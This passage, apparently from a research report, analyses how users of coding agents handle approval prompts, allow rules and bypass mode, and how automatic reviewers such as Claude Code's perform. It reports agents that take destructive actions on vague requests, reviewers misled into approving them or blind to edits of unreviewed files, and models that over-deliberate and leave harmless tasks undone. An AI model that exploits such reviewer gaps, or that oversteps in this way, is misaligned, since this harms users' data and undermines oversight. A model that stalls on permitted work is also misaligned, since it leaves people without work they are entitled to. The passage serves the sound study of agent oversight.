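Users of agents know what they asked for and often which files matter, whereas many security analysts may never see a customer's network diagrams. But users know less about a proposed action than a doctor knows about a prescription. The doctor chose the drug before the alert appeared and may already have weighed the risk, while a user who approves a command the agent chose, without reading it, has never considered the danger.

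Approval rates have the same problem as override rates. If 999 of every 1,000 actions are harmless, an attentive user should approve nearly all of them, and so will a user who never reads the prompts. The two would differ only in how they respond to the dangerous action.

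## How users of coding agents handle and switch off approval prompts

OpenAI's April 2026 case against strict checks depends on the claim that more frequent interruptions lead more people to turn on full access, write overly broad allow rules or approve commands they do not understand. Trębacz and colleagues say that the actions Codex has to stop and ask about are often mundane network calls or simple Python scripts. They add that the model's training still discourages harmful commands even with full access.

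OpenAI has published few numbers on how users handle approval prompts. Among its own staff, it found a "sizable minority" who let Codex run every command beginning with `python` without approval. One settings file always allowed Codex to start a second copy of itself with no sandbox or approvals. OpenAI does not report whether people who faced more prompts were more likely to grant such permissions. Anthropic has published much more about how people use Claude Code.

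### Approved commands and rejected plans

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, it put the figure at 97%. Allow rules should have lowered the rate, because they remove prompts for the routine commands that people approve most readily. Unless Anthropic changed how it counted, something else outweighed this effect. Users may have grown more tired, the agent may have proposed better commands, or the users who refused most often may have switched to the automatic reviewer.

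Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click reflexively, although it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Users still refuse 30 prompts in every 1,000. Even if 10 in every 1,000 were dangerous, ten times the base rate used in earlier sections, most refusals would have to be for some other reason, such as that the command would waste time or do the job the wrong way.

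OpenAI's reviewer refuses even less often. Trębacz and colleagues tested it on out-of-sandbox requests that OpenAI's staff had already approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. If its decisions are roughly right, the staff were right to approve almost all of those requests.

Users respond very differently to plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval. Anthropic cites this as evidence that people do scrutinize some requests. However, a plan contains many decisions. If a user would accept each step of a 16-step plan 97% of the time, independently of the others, they would find something to reject in about 39% of plans (1 − 0.97^16). The same level of care could therefore produce both figures.

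People may also want more say over plans than over commands. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a model classified the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but 20% of those about how to do it. Someone who wants to set the goal and leave the commands to the agent will reject many plans and few commands, even without approval fatigue. But dangerous steps are often decisions about how to do a task. In the first section's example, the researcher asked for a clean-up, and the agent chose to delete `run_tmp_2`.

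### Allow rules and bypass mode

Anthropic's August post also counted the ways people avoid prompts altogether:

| What Anthropic counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Have manually created an allow rule for shell commands | 49.5% of active command-line users |
| Allow any shell command | 5% |
| Allow any command for an interpreter such as Python or Node | Another 43% |
| Have ever used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% of users |
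| Start in bypass mode | 25% of interactive sessions |

A rule that allows an interpreter permits almost as much as one that allows every shell command. Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all command-line users or only of those who created a rule. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who created a shell rule has one that permits almost anything. If they are shares of those who created a rule, about 24% of all users have such a permissive rule.

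The 62% is harder to interpret because it combines people who always bypass the prompts with people who once clicked "don't ask again" for a single harmless command. The 25% is closer to u, the share of use in bypass mode in the earlier equation, but it counts sessions rather than actions. Sessions without prompts may well include more actions, which would make u higher than 25%. However, Anthropic does not say how many of these sessions ran in isolated environments, where bypassing the prompts does little harm.

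The security company UpGuard (2026) examined 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had published on GitHub. Of these, 14.5% allowed any Python command, 22.2% allowed any use of the deletion command `rm`, and 19.7% let the agent send code to a remote repository without asking. UpGuard also found that 29% allowed `find`, which searches for files but can also run other programs, and it thinks many users did not realize this. Only 1.1% of the files contained a rule forbidding anything.

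UpGuard sells security services, so it may benefit from reporting risks. Developers usually keep these files private, so those who published them may be less careful than most. Each file covers only one project. Still, the files show, independently of Anthropic's statistics, that broad rules are common.

According to UpGuard, Claude Code offers to add an allow rule after repeatedly asking for approval of similar actions, and the suggested rule may cover a command with any arguments. A user who only wants to stop prompts about one script may therefore let the agent run every script. A stricter check that causes more prompts also leads to more of these offers, so it could result in broader permissions even if users aren't frustrated.

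When Anthropic described Claude Code's automatic reviewer in March, it said many users set up blanket approval rules "for convenience". In a small study of 16 people, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts. Such rules stay in force after the prompt is dismissed, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) says they reduce fatigue but silently widen what the agent may do. Claude Code's reviewer ignores the broadest rules, but they apply again as soon as the user returns to manual approval.

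Some users say that prompts drove them or their colleagues towards bypass mode. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* linked 80 of its 290 problem reports to automatic approval, and explained that some users accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session. Problem reports cannot show how common this is, because people rarely report sessions where nothing went wrong.

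Anthropic's customers report similar experiences. The payroll company Gusto adopted the automatic reviewer because fatigue was pushing its engineers towards skipping the checks. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that engineers at the self-driving company Nuro hated the prompts, but the company considered it too dangerous to skip them. One Nuro engineer, Kai Zhou, had begun building a substitute that approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the rest to a person. Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, and they talk mostly about speed. But Nuro's case shows that frustrated engineers don't necessarily end up using bypass mode if their employer forbids it.

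### What changes with experience

Experienced users approve fewer actions by hand. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

Fatigue with Claude Code's prompts could explain the rise in use without approvals, but it is less likely to explain why newer users already ran 20% of their use that way. The heaviest users may also have been different from the start. The study covered accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published it in February had averaged about five a day. Anthropic describes the rise as a steady accumulation of trust, and adds that some users may have been changing a default they never wanted.

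Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is everything the agent does between receiving a message and stopping.) Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. Someone who approves every action can redirect the agent at the approval prompt, so they have less need to interrupt it. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which would need more intervention whatever the settings.

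In *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, the news site The Decoder took the same figures to mean that experienced users do not intervene much more often. The interruption rate nearly doubled per turn, but it is low per action. Anthropic's later study of expertise found an average of about ten actions per turn, so interrupting 9% of turns would mean about nine interruptions per 1,000 actions.

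Few of those interruptions seem to be about danger. Among 500,000 that a model sorted by cause, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the five most common reasons was a dangerous action, although some of the corrections may have prevented harm. Interrupting works only if the user notices in time. A researcher watching the clean-up could stop an agent taking the wrong approach to a long job, but would probably be too late to stop a single deletion command.

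Researchers outside Anthropic found a lower and steadier interruption rate. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, with no clear change over the months of the study. The study tracked the rate by date, not by each user's experience, so it does not contradict Anthropic's result.

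The developers were far more likely to object after the agent had finished. They corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, and did so about as often when the agent had written nearly all the code. People who hand over most of the work evidently still check the results. Checking afterwards helps with faulty code, which the agent can rewrite, but not with data it has already deleted or leaked.

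It can also be reasonable to give an agent more freedom as it improves, because an agent that succeeds more often needs less correction. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. However, an agent can complete a task unsafely, and a user who has watched it succeed hundreds of times has learned little about a danger that appears once in several thousand actions.

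### What users say about their own attention

Records of clicks do not show whether users read the prompts, so Salerno and colleagues asked about this in their interviews and survey. The 107 people who answered the survey's questions about permissions could choose more than one answer.

| What respondents said | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| They read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim them | 33.6% |
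| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| They refuse blanket permissions and want to be asked each time | 22.4% |

Saving attention for deletions and other risky requests would be a sensible way to handle hundreds of prompts. If people really do this, a high overall approval rate is a poor measure of how many dangers they miss. But testers in the Anthropic experiment approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands, which doesn't fit well with that explanation. Either the testers behaved differently because nothing of theirs was at risk, or people overestimate how well they pick out risky requests.

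Some evidence suggests that users overestimate how much attention they pay to permission requests. In the same survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, yet fewer than half said they read the requests carefully. Salerno and colleagues think more people have probably become less careful than the 33.6% who admitted it. In *Options, Not Clicks*, only 3 of the 16 participants said they read prompts carefully. All of these participants were volunteers, so people with strong opinions about permissions may be overrepresented.

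Careful programmers may focus on reviewing code rather than approval prompts. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) cites a survey of 203 users of coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. Programmers can review and test finished code when they have time, but a prompt interrupts other work and holds up the agent until someone answers.

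The interviews suggest several reasons for approving prompts quickly. One practitioner worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. A third said they stopped reviewing when a deadline was three hours away. Others paid less attention because the agent was working in a sandbox, which is a good reason if the sandbox contains nothing valuable. At least one person had become more cautious after reading horror stories about agents.

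Salerno and colleagues therefore warn developers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. A system that learned from the approvals of someone rushing to meet a deadline would keep approving the same actions after the deadline passed.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared harm under manual approval and under the automatic reviewer. It used Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share data for training and analysis. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that rated at least 7 out of 10 for severity, where 7 is comparable to deleting rows from a production database. The share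 was 2.4% among flagged sessions with the automatic reviewer, which also had lower shares at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of reviewer sessions, the shares above would mean 63 seriously harmful sessions with manual approval and 72 with the reviewer, even though the reviewer's share is lower. Manual approval has the higher overall rate of seriously harmful sessions only if reviewer sessions were less than about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged. Anthropic does not give the flagging rates.

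Users also chose their own settings, which could bias the comparison. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck that he leaves the automatic reviewer on for most tasks but checks each action by hand when a session involves production infrastructure. If others do the same, manual sessions will include more opportunities for serious harm, and manual approval will look worse than it is. It could also look better than it is if people who choose to approve each action are more careful in general.

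Even with manual approval, a person may not see every command. Someone with a broad allow rule gets no prompt for the commands it covers, so some of the harm in manual sessions may have come from these rules and not from careless clicking. The comparison is useful to a company choosing a default because it reflects how people actually configure the agent. But it does not show how well people judge the prompts they see, and it does not measure the harm in bypass mode, which OpenAI argues strictness leads people to use.

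### Separating fatigue from its rivals

The records fit at least four explanations for why people approve quickly and turn off prompts. They may be tired, trust the agent because of its past work, want to work faster, or be seeing prompts for harmless actions. More than one of these is probably true. Harmless actions must account for much of the approval rate. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of nearly a million actions by agents using its public service were irreversible, and many of those would have been as ordinary as sending an email to a customer. But this does not explain why people would write rules that also permit dangerous commands.

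Usage records cannot separate these explanations because nobody knows which approved actions were dangerous or what the same users would have done with fewer prompts. People who see many prompts may also do different work from people who see few. A large share of users clearly avoid prompts, but it is still unknown how many more would do so if the check became a little stricter.

A vendor could find out with a randomized trial. It would assign some users to the usual threshold and others to a higher one that produces, say, half as many prompts, while both groups used the same model on their own projects for several months. With the users' consent, it would occasionally replace the text of a harmless prompt with a dangerous command, as Anthropic did with its testers. The explanations predict different results:

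| Main cause | Planted dangers refused by the group with fewer prompts | Bypass use in that group |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | More than in the other group | Lower |
| Earned trust | About the same | About the same |
| Desire for speed | About the same | Lower |
| Harmless prompts | About the same, and high in both groups | About the same, mostly in isolated environments |

If trust is the cause, people should also become more careful after the agent makes a visible mistake. The trial would not need to be large by a vendor's standards. By the usual sample-size formula, an 80% chance of detecting a fall in bypass use from 25% to 22% would require about 3,200 users per group. Detecting a rise in refusals from 14% to 20% would require about 630 per group, with one planted command per person.

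Anthropic's change of default offers a rougher test. On August 14, 2026, it began turning the automatic reviewer on by default in new sessions on its individual and team plans, while large organisations and API users kept the old default for now. If prompts had been driving people to bypass mode, use of that mode should have fallen on the individual and team plans relative to the others. The effect might be small, since people who had already set their own default kept it unless they accepted an offer to switch. The reviewer also adds a check for people who previously used bypass mode, but it may be a weaker check for those who used to approve each action carefully themselves.

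## Tests of automatic reviewers that replace the human

Claude Code's automatic reviewer is now the default in interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). It missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study with paid testers but 81% of the dangerous actions in an independent test. Anthropic's study did not measure false alarms, but the independent test and several others did.

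### How Claude Code's reviewer decides

Many actions never reach the reviewer. Claude Code lets the agent read and search files without a check. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project unchecked, because the user can look over those edits later through version control. The reviewer handles shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files outside the project.

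Anthropic built the reviewer in two stages. The first is a quick filter that reads the record of the session and gives a one-word answer, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. Actions that the filter clears run at once. When it flags an action, the model reads the same record again with instructions to reason carefully, and the second answer decides. The slow, compute-heavy reasoning happens only for the minority of actions that the filter flags. Because the second stage reviews only those actions, it can reduce false alarms but can't catch dangerous actions that the filter missed, and it adds a miss whenever it releases a dangerous action that the filter flagged.

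The record leaves out the agent's own explanations and the results of its commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. When Anthropic restored both in a test, the reviewer was worse at catching overreach. A version that read only the agent's commands, without the user's messages, missed the fewest dangers but blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

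In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the filter alone and for the two stages together:

| Test set | Filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff: false alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach: misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside: misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 52 real cases matter most, because an agent attempted each of them in actual work, but 52 is a small number. A miss rate of 17% means about nine cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. For the filter alone, the interval is about 2% to 17%. (No whole number of cases out of 52 gives exactly 6.6%, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.)

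Anthropic's selection of cases could also make the miss rate look too low. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the test set excludes dangers that nobody noticed. Those may be harder for a model to catch too.

### The price of fewer false alarms

The second stage spares 8.1% of harmless actions from a block and lets through another 10.4% of dangerous ones. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, it prevents about 81 false alarms per 1,000 actions and adds about 0.104 misses. It is therefore worthwhile only if:

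M / F < (999 × 0.081) / (1 × 0.104) ≈ 780

By adding the second stage, Anthropic in effect treated one miss as no worse than 780 false alarms. That limit is rough because the test set is small. The second stage added five or six misses among the 52 cases, and the 95% interval for that increase puts the limit anywhere from about 370 to 1,700 false alarms. If one action in 100 were dangerous, the limit would be only about 77.

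Earlier sections treated a miss as either 50 or 2,400 times as bad as a false alarm, and these ratios fall on either side of 780. Over 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, the total loss at a ratio of 50 would be 882F with the filter alone and 125F with both stages. At a ratio of 2,400, it would be about 2,430F with the filter alone and about 4,120F with both stages. Either arrangement would be far better than no check at the higher ratio.

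If an agent needs ten seconds to retry after a false alarm, 780 retries take a little over two hours, and many misses would destroy more work than that. By this estimate, the second stage looks too lenient for any action that could do serious damage. However, Claude Code goes back to asking the user after 20 blocks in a session, so false alarms can bring back the prompts that the reviewer was supposed to replace. The filter alone would reach that limit after about 235 harmless actions, compared with 5,000 for both stages.

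One option is to make the reviewer stricter only where a miss would be very harmful. Anthropic says it has since done this for data leaks. By August 2026, it had classed sending code or secrets to an outside destination as something the reviewer should never approve, even if the user asks for it.

The share of sessions with a block doesn't show how many dangerous actions a reviewer caught, because false alarms also cause blocks. Anthropic cites the fact that about 10% of sessions at Gusto include a block as evidence that the reviewer is useful. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, false alarms alone would put a block in about 10% of sessions if each session had 26 reviewed actions, all harmless.

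### Codex's reviewer at the edge of the sandbox

OpenAI's Auto-review examines only actions that need to leave the sandbox, such as a blocked network request or an edit outside the workspace. The reviewer is a Codex agent, and it reads more than Claude Code's reviewer does, because OpenAI gives it the results of earlier commands as well as the commands. It can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does. In the clean-up example, it could see a folder listing that named another team as the owner of `run_tmp_2`.

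Trębacz and colleagues use a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI to illustrate how often the automatic reviewer is needed. Of these, 9,280 ran in the sandbox without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied 7. Codex found another way forward after four of the denials and asked the user after the other three. With manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

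Auto-review agreed with 99.1% of approvals by OpenAI's staff. If the staff were always right, its false-alarm rate was 0.9% of reviewed requests, or less than 0.1% of all actions. To measure misses, OpenAI used synthetic cases of overreach, including unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. The reviewer denied 90.3% of them and missed 9.7%. OpenAI does not say how many cases it used.

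This doesn't show that Codex's reviewer misses fewer dangers than Claude Code's. Anthropic's reviewer missed 5.7% of synthetic cases but 17% of real ones, and Auto-review might show a similar gap if OpenAI tested it on real overreach. Auto-review's miss rate also excludes everything that happens inside the sandbox.

Dangerous requests at the sandbox boundary may be rarer than one in 1,000 actions, although seven denials in an illustrative snapshot are weak evidence. A false-alarm rate of 0.9% would by itself produce about 6.5 denials in 720 requests, close to the seven reported. If 10 of the 10,000 actions had been dangerous and had all reached the reviewer, we would expect about nine more denials.

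Testers have misled both companies' reviewers into approving harmful actions, and OpenAI does not expect this kind of system to provide firm guarantees.

### When the request is vague

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the dangerous action, such as a deletion or a forced update that overwrites a shared copy of the code, but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. Sometimes it read consent into a general request, although a user who writes "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to a forced update. In other cases, it treated the user's approval of a similar earlier action as approval of the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

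Ji and colleagues tested Claude Code's reviewer for this weakness in April 2026. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts based on four kinds of maintenance work: cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and clearing out files left by earlier builds. Each prompt makes the user's general aim clear but leaves something open, such as which items the agent may touch or how many. The agent made 253 changes, and they compared each decision to allow or block with a reference answer.

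The dangerous changes got through 81.0% of the time (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the paper, gives the overall counts. Together with the rates that Ji and colleagues report, they imply this breakdown:

| What happened to the change | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Went ahead without review | 51 | 42 |
| Reviewer allowed it | 64 | 47 |
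| Reviewer blocked it | 27 | 22 |
| Total | 142 | 111 |

The reviewer missed 70.3% of the dangerous changes it examined and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. It therefore blocked dangerous changes (29.7%) about as often as harmless ones, so on these tasks it could not distinguish them, and moving the threshold would not have helped.

The 51 dangerous changes that escaped review were edits to files inside the project, which Claude Code allows without a check. Dangerous changes got through most often, 92.9% of the time, when the task was to clear out old build files. When the usual command-line tool was missing, the agent often edited the files that record the system's state instead, with much the same effect. In a real workplace the tool would usually be there, so agents may make these edits less often than they did in the test. But the test shows that an agent can do damage without running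 a shell command and without meaning to avoid the reviewer.

Ji and colleagues attribute the difference between 17% and 81% to different workloads and do not see a contradiction. They deliberately made all of their prompts ambiguous, whereas Anthropic's 52 cases had already seemed wrong to someone. Most of what Anthropic's staff do with Claude Code is also routine and easy for a reviewer to approve. In AmPermBench, a harmless action might differ from a dangerous one only in which branch it deletes. That could explain why the false-alarm rate was 0.4% in Anthropic's test and 31.9% in AmPermBench.

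The miss rate in ordinary use depends on how often dangerous actions arise from vague requests. If a quarter of dangerous actions resembled those in AmPermBench and the rest resembled Anthropic's cases, the reviewer would miss about 33% of them. The reviewer may be especially likely to miss actions with small targets. According to BestHub, the miss rate was 94.4% when the action affected a single object, as deleting one badly named folder would, and 77.6% when it used a broader selection.

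Some of the errors could also come from the labels. BestHub reports that Claude Opus, another Anthropic model, judged which actions were dangerous and that people then verified its judgements. The requests were so vague that reasonable people might disagree about some of the labels.

Since the test, Anthropic has given the reviewer access to whether a code repository is public or private and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Anthropic made changes of this kind after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, supplied synthetic attacks, and the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Some of those attacks were new to Anthropic, so it had not simply fixed known cases. But Anthropic did not report whether false alarms increased, so the reviewer may simply have become stricter.

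### When the permission is written down

Reviewers do much better when someone spells out who may do what. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept each action fixed and changed only the evidence that the user was allowed to take it. For example, a refund is legitimate while an employee holds delegated authority to issue it and forbidden after that authority ends. Each scenario had two versions with valid permission and two without, so a reviewer that always blocked refunds would get half of them wrong. Three security experts labelled the cases independently and agreed on 186 of 200.

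Of the eight guardrail set-ups, two made no mistakes on the 160 test cases. They used Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, and Safeguard, an open model that OpenAI built for applying written policies. Three others allowed between 6 and 17 of the 80 forbidden actions and refused between 8 and 15 of the 80 permitted ones. Another, Qwen3Guard, allowed every permitted action but also 72 of the forbidden ones. It checks for harmful content, and a refund request contains none whether or not it is authorized.

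Jing and colleagues gave the models a policy and a record of who had granted which permissions, while Claude Code's reviewer has to work out permission from a few informal messages. The perfect scores therefore don't mean that these models would have passed AmPermBench. The comparison suggests that missing evidence causes many of the consent errors, and that models can often apply a rule once they have it.

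A second test used 1,215 requests from public examples of formal access rules. Qwen3.5-27B approved only 1 of the 448 forbidden requests and refused 10 of the 767 permitted ones. Safeguard refused 174 of the permitted requests (23%), despite its perfect score on the first test. One came from an employee who wanted to see an expense claim she had submitted. Her permission followed indirectly from two other rules, and Safeguard missed the connection.

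Jing and colleagues also found that some apparent successes were broken reviews. When they asked a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, to set out its reasons in a structured form, it often produced answers that the software could not read, which the system treats as a reason to block the action. In one run, the system stopped all 80 forbidden actions, but 58 of those blocks came from unreadable answers and 22 from correct refusals. It also allowed only 10 of the 80 permitted actions. Forcing the model to use the right format raised that to 71 while still stopping every forbidden action. The two versions would therefore have looked equally safe in a test that used only forbidden actions.

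### When the command hides its effect

Even clear permission does not help if the reviewer cannot tell what a command will do. `make clean` normally deletes files that the computer can rebuild, but in a badly written project it could also delete the source code.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 tasks in which a program that the user asked for deletes or overwrites something important. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless program. They ran Claude Code with its automatic reviewer on both sets, using models from other companies in place of Anthropic's. The dangerous tasks ended in harm 62.7% of the time, and the reviewer blocked 3.9% of the safe twins.

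Wu and colleagues tested a more suspicious reviewer in their own test system by giving the same model the whole conversation and asking it to judge each command. Harm fell to 17.6%, but the model blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. When they added a report of what the command had done in a trial run, harm fell to 7.8% and false alarms to 1.0%.

On a broader set of 682 tasks, 14.8% ended in harm with Claude Code's reviewer, compared with 19.7% for the same agent without any approval step. If the reviewer had stopped 83% of the dangerous actions, as it did with Anthropic's 52 cases, we would expect about 3% to end in harm. Several things could explain the shortfall. The agent ran inside Claude Code in one case and in a simpler program in the other, and Anthropic's own models might have reviewed the commands better. Wu and colleagues were also promoting a rival system. Still, like AmPermBench,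 the result suggests that the reviewer catches fewer dangers when they are not apparent from the wording of a command.

### What extra strictness buys

In *PARALLAX*, Fokou (2026) tested the system of that name at a default and a strict setting. The system checks an agent's actions with fixed rules, then classifiers, and then, if necessary, a separate language model. The default setting stopped 277 of 280 harmful actions and none of 50 harmless ones. The strict setting stopped all 280 harmful actions but also 18 (36%) of the harmless ones.

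In their second test, Jing and colleagues added strictness another way, by letting an action run only if two reviewers both approved it. Adding Qwen3.5-27B to the weaker Qwen3.5-9B removed 260 of 261 wrong approvals and lost only 8 correct ones. Adding Safeguard to Qwen3.5-27B removed its only wrong approval but lost 171 correct ones.

The calculation used for Claude Code's second stage gives a price for each of these changes, again assuming that one action in 1,000 is dangerous:

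| Stricter choice | Extra harmless actions blocked | Extra dangerous actions stopped | Worthwhile if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add Qwen3.5-27B to Qwen3.5-9B | 1.0% | 58% | 18 false alarms |
| Use only the first filter in Claude Code | 8.1% | 10.4% | 780 false alarms |
| Use the strict setting in PARALLAX | 36% | 1.1% | 34,000 false alarms |
| Add Safeguard to Qwen3.5-27B | 22% | 0.2% | 100,000 false alarms |

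A second reviewer is well worth adding if the first is weak and the second is good. When the first already catches nearly everything, the second has little left to find but still raises false alarms of its own. The two largest false-alarm figures are very uncertain because they rest on one wrong approval and three missed attacks. But even if the strict PARALLAX setting stopped an extra 3% of dangerous actions, which is close to the top of the 95% interval, its figure would still be about 12,000 false alarms.

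A poorly matched classifier caused 14 of PARALLAX's 18 false alarms. Fokou had trained it to recognise suspicious text, not to judge actions such as writing a file or sending an email. The default setting skips the classifier for those actions and passes them to the language model. A better classifier might let a strict setting run with far fewer false alarms.

The default setting blocked none of the 50 harmless actions, but with so small a sample, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%. At that rate, if one action in 1,000 were dangerous, PARALLAX would block about 70 harmless actions for every dangerous one it stopped. Fokou also added rules after early tests exposed gaps, which may have fitted the system to its own test.

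## What extra deliberation by the agent costs and prevents

An agent can also check its own actions before any reviewer or user sees them. Checking a step that didn't need it is a false alarm too. This over-deliberation uses computation and time, and it can make the agent worse at its task and bother the user with needless questions.

### Computation and delay

Much of an agent's reasoning makes no difference to what it does. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Think?*, took records of successful runs and deleted the reasoning one step at a time. They kept a deletion only if the model remained almost as likely to take the same actions from that step onwards. They then trained a small open model to skip this kind of reasoning. On four benchmarks, it generated 32% to 80% less reasoning than with standard training and succeeded about as often.

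A model can also reason until it reaches its length limit. In *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink* (2026), the small open model Phi-4-reasoning did so on 164 of 165 multi-step tasks and got about 12% of those right. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that longer reasoning often improves results up to a point and then makes them worse.

### Planning instead of looking

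Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, studied how 19 models fixed real software faults. They defined overthinking as relying on internal reasoning instead of seeking feedback from the environment. A language model scored each run for overthinking from 0 to 10 without being shown whether the fix had worked. The signs it scored were endless planning, issuing several dependent actions without waiting for results between them, and ending the task based on predicted rather than observed results.

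The results section covers 3,908 runs, although the abstract gives 4,018. Each extra point on the overthinking score went with a fall in the share of faults fixed of about 8 percentage points among models trained to reason and about 16 among other models. This is a correlation, and a difficult fault could cause both long planning and failure.

The score also doesn't measure how much a model thinks. OpenAI's o1 scored slightly higher when set to low reasoning effort (2.77) than to high effort (2.43), and it fixed fewer faults:

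| How the researchers ran o1 | Faults fixed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| High effort, once | 29.1% | $1,400 |
| Low effort, once | 21.0% | $400 |
| Low effort, twice, keeping the run with less overthinking | 27.3% | $800 |
| Low effort, three times, keeping the run with least overthinking | 30.3% | $1,200 |

More thinking therefore did help o1, but it was an expensive way to get the improvement. (The costs cover only the runs, not the model that scored them.)

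A high score also doesn't mean that an agent is too cautious. Listing the contents of `run_tmp_2` before deleting it keeps the score low, because the agent is seeking feedback. Writing three paragraphs guessing what the folder contains is overthinking and raises the score. Issuing several dependent actions at once raises it too, although an agent that does this is checking too little.

### Harm prevented and work left undone

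Many experiments on careful agents measure only the harm that caution prevents. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) told agents to pause before each step and reflect on whether to proceed. With this instruction, the share of tasks in which Claude Opus 4 blindly pursued the goal fell from 63.3% to 21.1%. But all 90 tasks contained a problem, so the result does not show how much harmless work the agent would have left undone.

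In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) measured both what extra deliberation costs and what it prevents. In one of their 600 scenarios, the agent has to book a spa session for a client called Mei. According to one page, the session uses a hot tub at 40°C. According to another, Mei is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38°C. Neither page looks dangerous on its own, so the agent has to combine them to see the risk. Each scenario has a harmless twin, and in Mei's the water is at 32°C.

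The table compares each model with less and more thinking. For most models this means thinking off and on, but GPT-6.1-sol always reasons, so its figures compare low and high effort. The last column uses the calculation from the previous section to show how many unfinished harmless tasks one harm must outweigh before the extra thinking is worthwhile. It assumes that one task in 1,000 is dangerous and ignores the cost of computation.

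| Model | Harmful tasks carried out | Harmless tasks completed | Worthwhile if one harm outweighs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 | 70.9% → 17.5% | 94.4% → 93.0% | 26 unfinished tasks |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 75.6% → 40.4% | 93.1% → 91.8% | 37 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 78.0% → 51.9% | 99.1% → 98.0% | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 91.6% → 47.3% | 99.6% → 95.3% | 97 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 3.6% → 0.2% | 83.6% → 24.2% | 17,000 |
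| Claude Opus 5 | 0.7% → 0.2% | 65.5% → 41.8% | 47,000 |

Whether extra thinking is worthwhile can depend on the model. For the DeepSeek and Qwen models, it prevented a great deal of harm and left few tasks unfinished. GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Opus 5 already did little harm, and more thinking mainly kept them from finishing. At high effort, GPT-6.1-sol usually continued without making progress until it reached the 40-step limit, on tasks that need 10 to 12 steps. The figure for Claude Opus 5 is very rough because it rests on a drop from about three harmful runs to one. Both of these models might also finish more often in a different test set-up.

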